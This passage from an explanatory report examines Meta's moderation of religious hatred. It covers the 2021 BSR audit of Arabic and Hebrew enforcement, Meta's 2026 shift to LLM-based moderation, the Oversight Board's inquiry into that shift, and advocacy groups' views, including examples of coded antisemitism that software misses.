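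The best-known audit of posts about Israel and Palestine covers the fighting of May 2021. Meta commissioned it from the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility, which published it in 2022. The audit found that, relative to the number of users, Meta had wrongly removed more content in Arabic than in Hebrew and had left up more violating content in Hebrew. One reason was that Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew. Palestinians therefore lost lawful posts, while Hebrew-language attacks on them were more likely to stay online. Some of the wrongful removals came from Meta's rules on terrorist organisations, so a better hate speech detector would not have prevented all of them.

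Human Rights Watch examined 1,050 cases from October and November 2023 in which Instagram or Facebook had removed or otherwise suppressed content. All but one involved peaceful support for Palestinians. The organisation had asked users to send in examples, so the cases are good evidence that wrongful suppression occurred, but they cannot be used to estimate how often it occurred or how much more often it affected these posts than posts supporting Israel.

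Moving a threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so some of these cases need a different remedy. A Hebrew classifier would catch attacks in Hebrew, which the threshold for Arabic posts does not affect, and a model that distinguished posts condemning the Holocaust from posts denying it could reduce both kinds of error.

A fault in a central system can also cause many more errors at once than a single reviewer who misunderstands a rule. Meta reported that a bug in late 2025 more than doubled the number of false positives for a very brief period.

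### LLMs as moderators in 2026

In March 2026 Meta announced that it would gradually move much of its enforcement to more advanced AI systems and rely less on outside contractors (Meta, 2026). The new tools are built on LLMs, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). They cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, up from about 80 languages under the older systems. Meta expects them to adapt to slang, emoji and regional code words, all of which people use to hide religious hatred.

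Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) reports that the company compares each system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers and deploys the system only if it consistently does better than existing methods. People still write the policies and make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts. Meta does not promise in the document that a person will decide every appeal about an individual post.

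In early results, one system found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as human review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes, and another stopped 5,000 attempts a day to steal login details. Meta published no comparable result for hateful conduct. Spotting a scam or a sexual solicitation may be easier than deciding whether a joke attacks Muslims or mocks people who do, so these gains may not carry over.

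### The Oversight Board's inquiry

On 1 October 2026 the Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its moderation decisions, opened an inquiry into LLM moderation across the industry. In *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), the Board lists possible benefits such as fewer wrongful removals, better explanations to users and less exposure of reviewers to disturbing material. It also warns of bias, invented output, and poor understanding of sarcasm, humour and coded language, and asks whether the systems can be trusted in a crisis.

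The Board asked for evidence on how LLMs compare with classifiers and human reviewers, when a case should go to a person, and how outsiders could audit the results. Its early, confidential access to Meta's system should make its advice better informed, but outsiders can check its conclusions only if the Board or Meta publishes the underlying figures.

CyberWell's submission (2026) focuses on antisemitism that software misses. One example is an AI-generated video of Hitler dancing at Auschwitz, with a caption that uses a juice box emoji because "juice" sounds like "Jews". CyberWell also asks for consistent enforcement against accounts with many followers and for better moderation of comments, usernames and audio.

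Comments are difficult to classify because software may read them without the post they answer. The Jerusalem Post's *CyberWell publishes guidelines to ensure AI safety standards, combat hate* describes replies to a news post about the murder of Israeli embassy workers in Washington. Some users praised "the half moustache guy", meaning Hitler. Others wrote "promised 3,000 years ago" to mock the Jewish connection to the Land of Israel. Giving an LLM the news post would help it recognise the Hitler comments as praise for a murderer of Jews. The "promised" comments are harder to classify because the same words could criticise a religious argument for a territorial claim. Even with more context, the platform would still have to decide which definition of antisemitism to apply.

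Groups with different priorities disagreed about automation when Meta changed its system in 2025. FIRE, an American free speech organisation, welcomed the plan to limit automated flagging to the most severe violations. SMEX, a digital rights group based in Beirut, objected that user reports are generally less reliable because they depend on individual judgement and people use reporting tools inconsistently. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, another digital rights group, condemned the looser rules on hatred but also argued that sincere reforms could protect both free expression and marginalised users. An LLM that follows a written policy more accurately could satisfy some of these demands at once, but FIRE and CyberWell would still want different posts to stay up.
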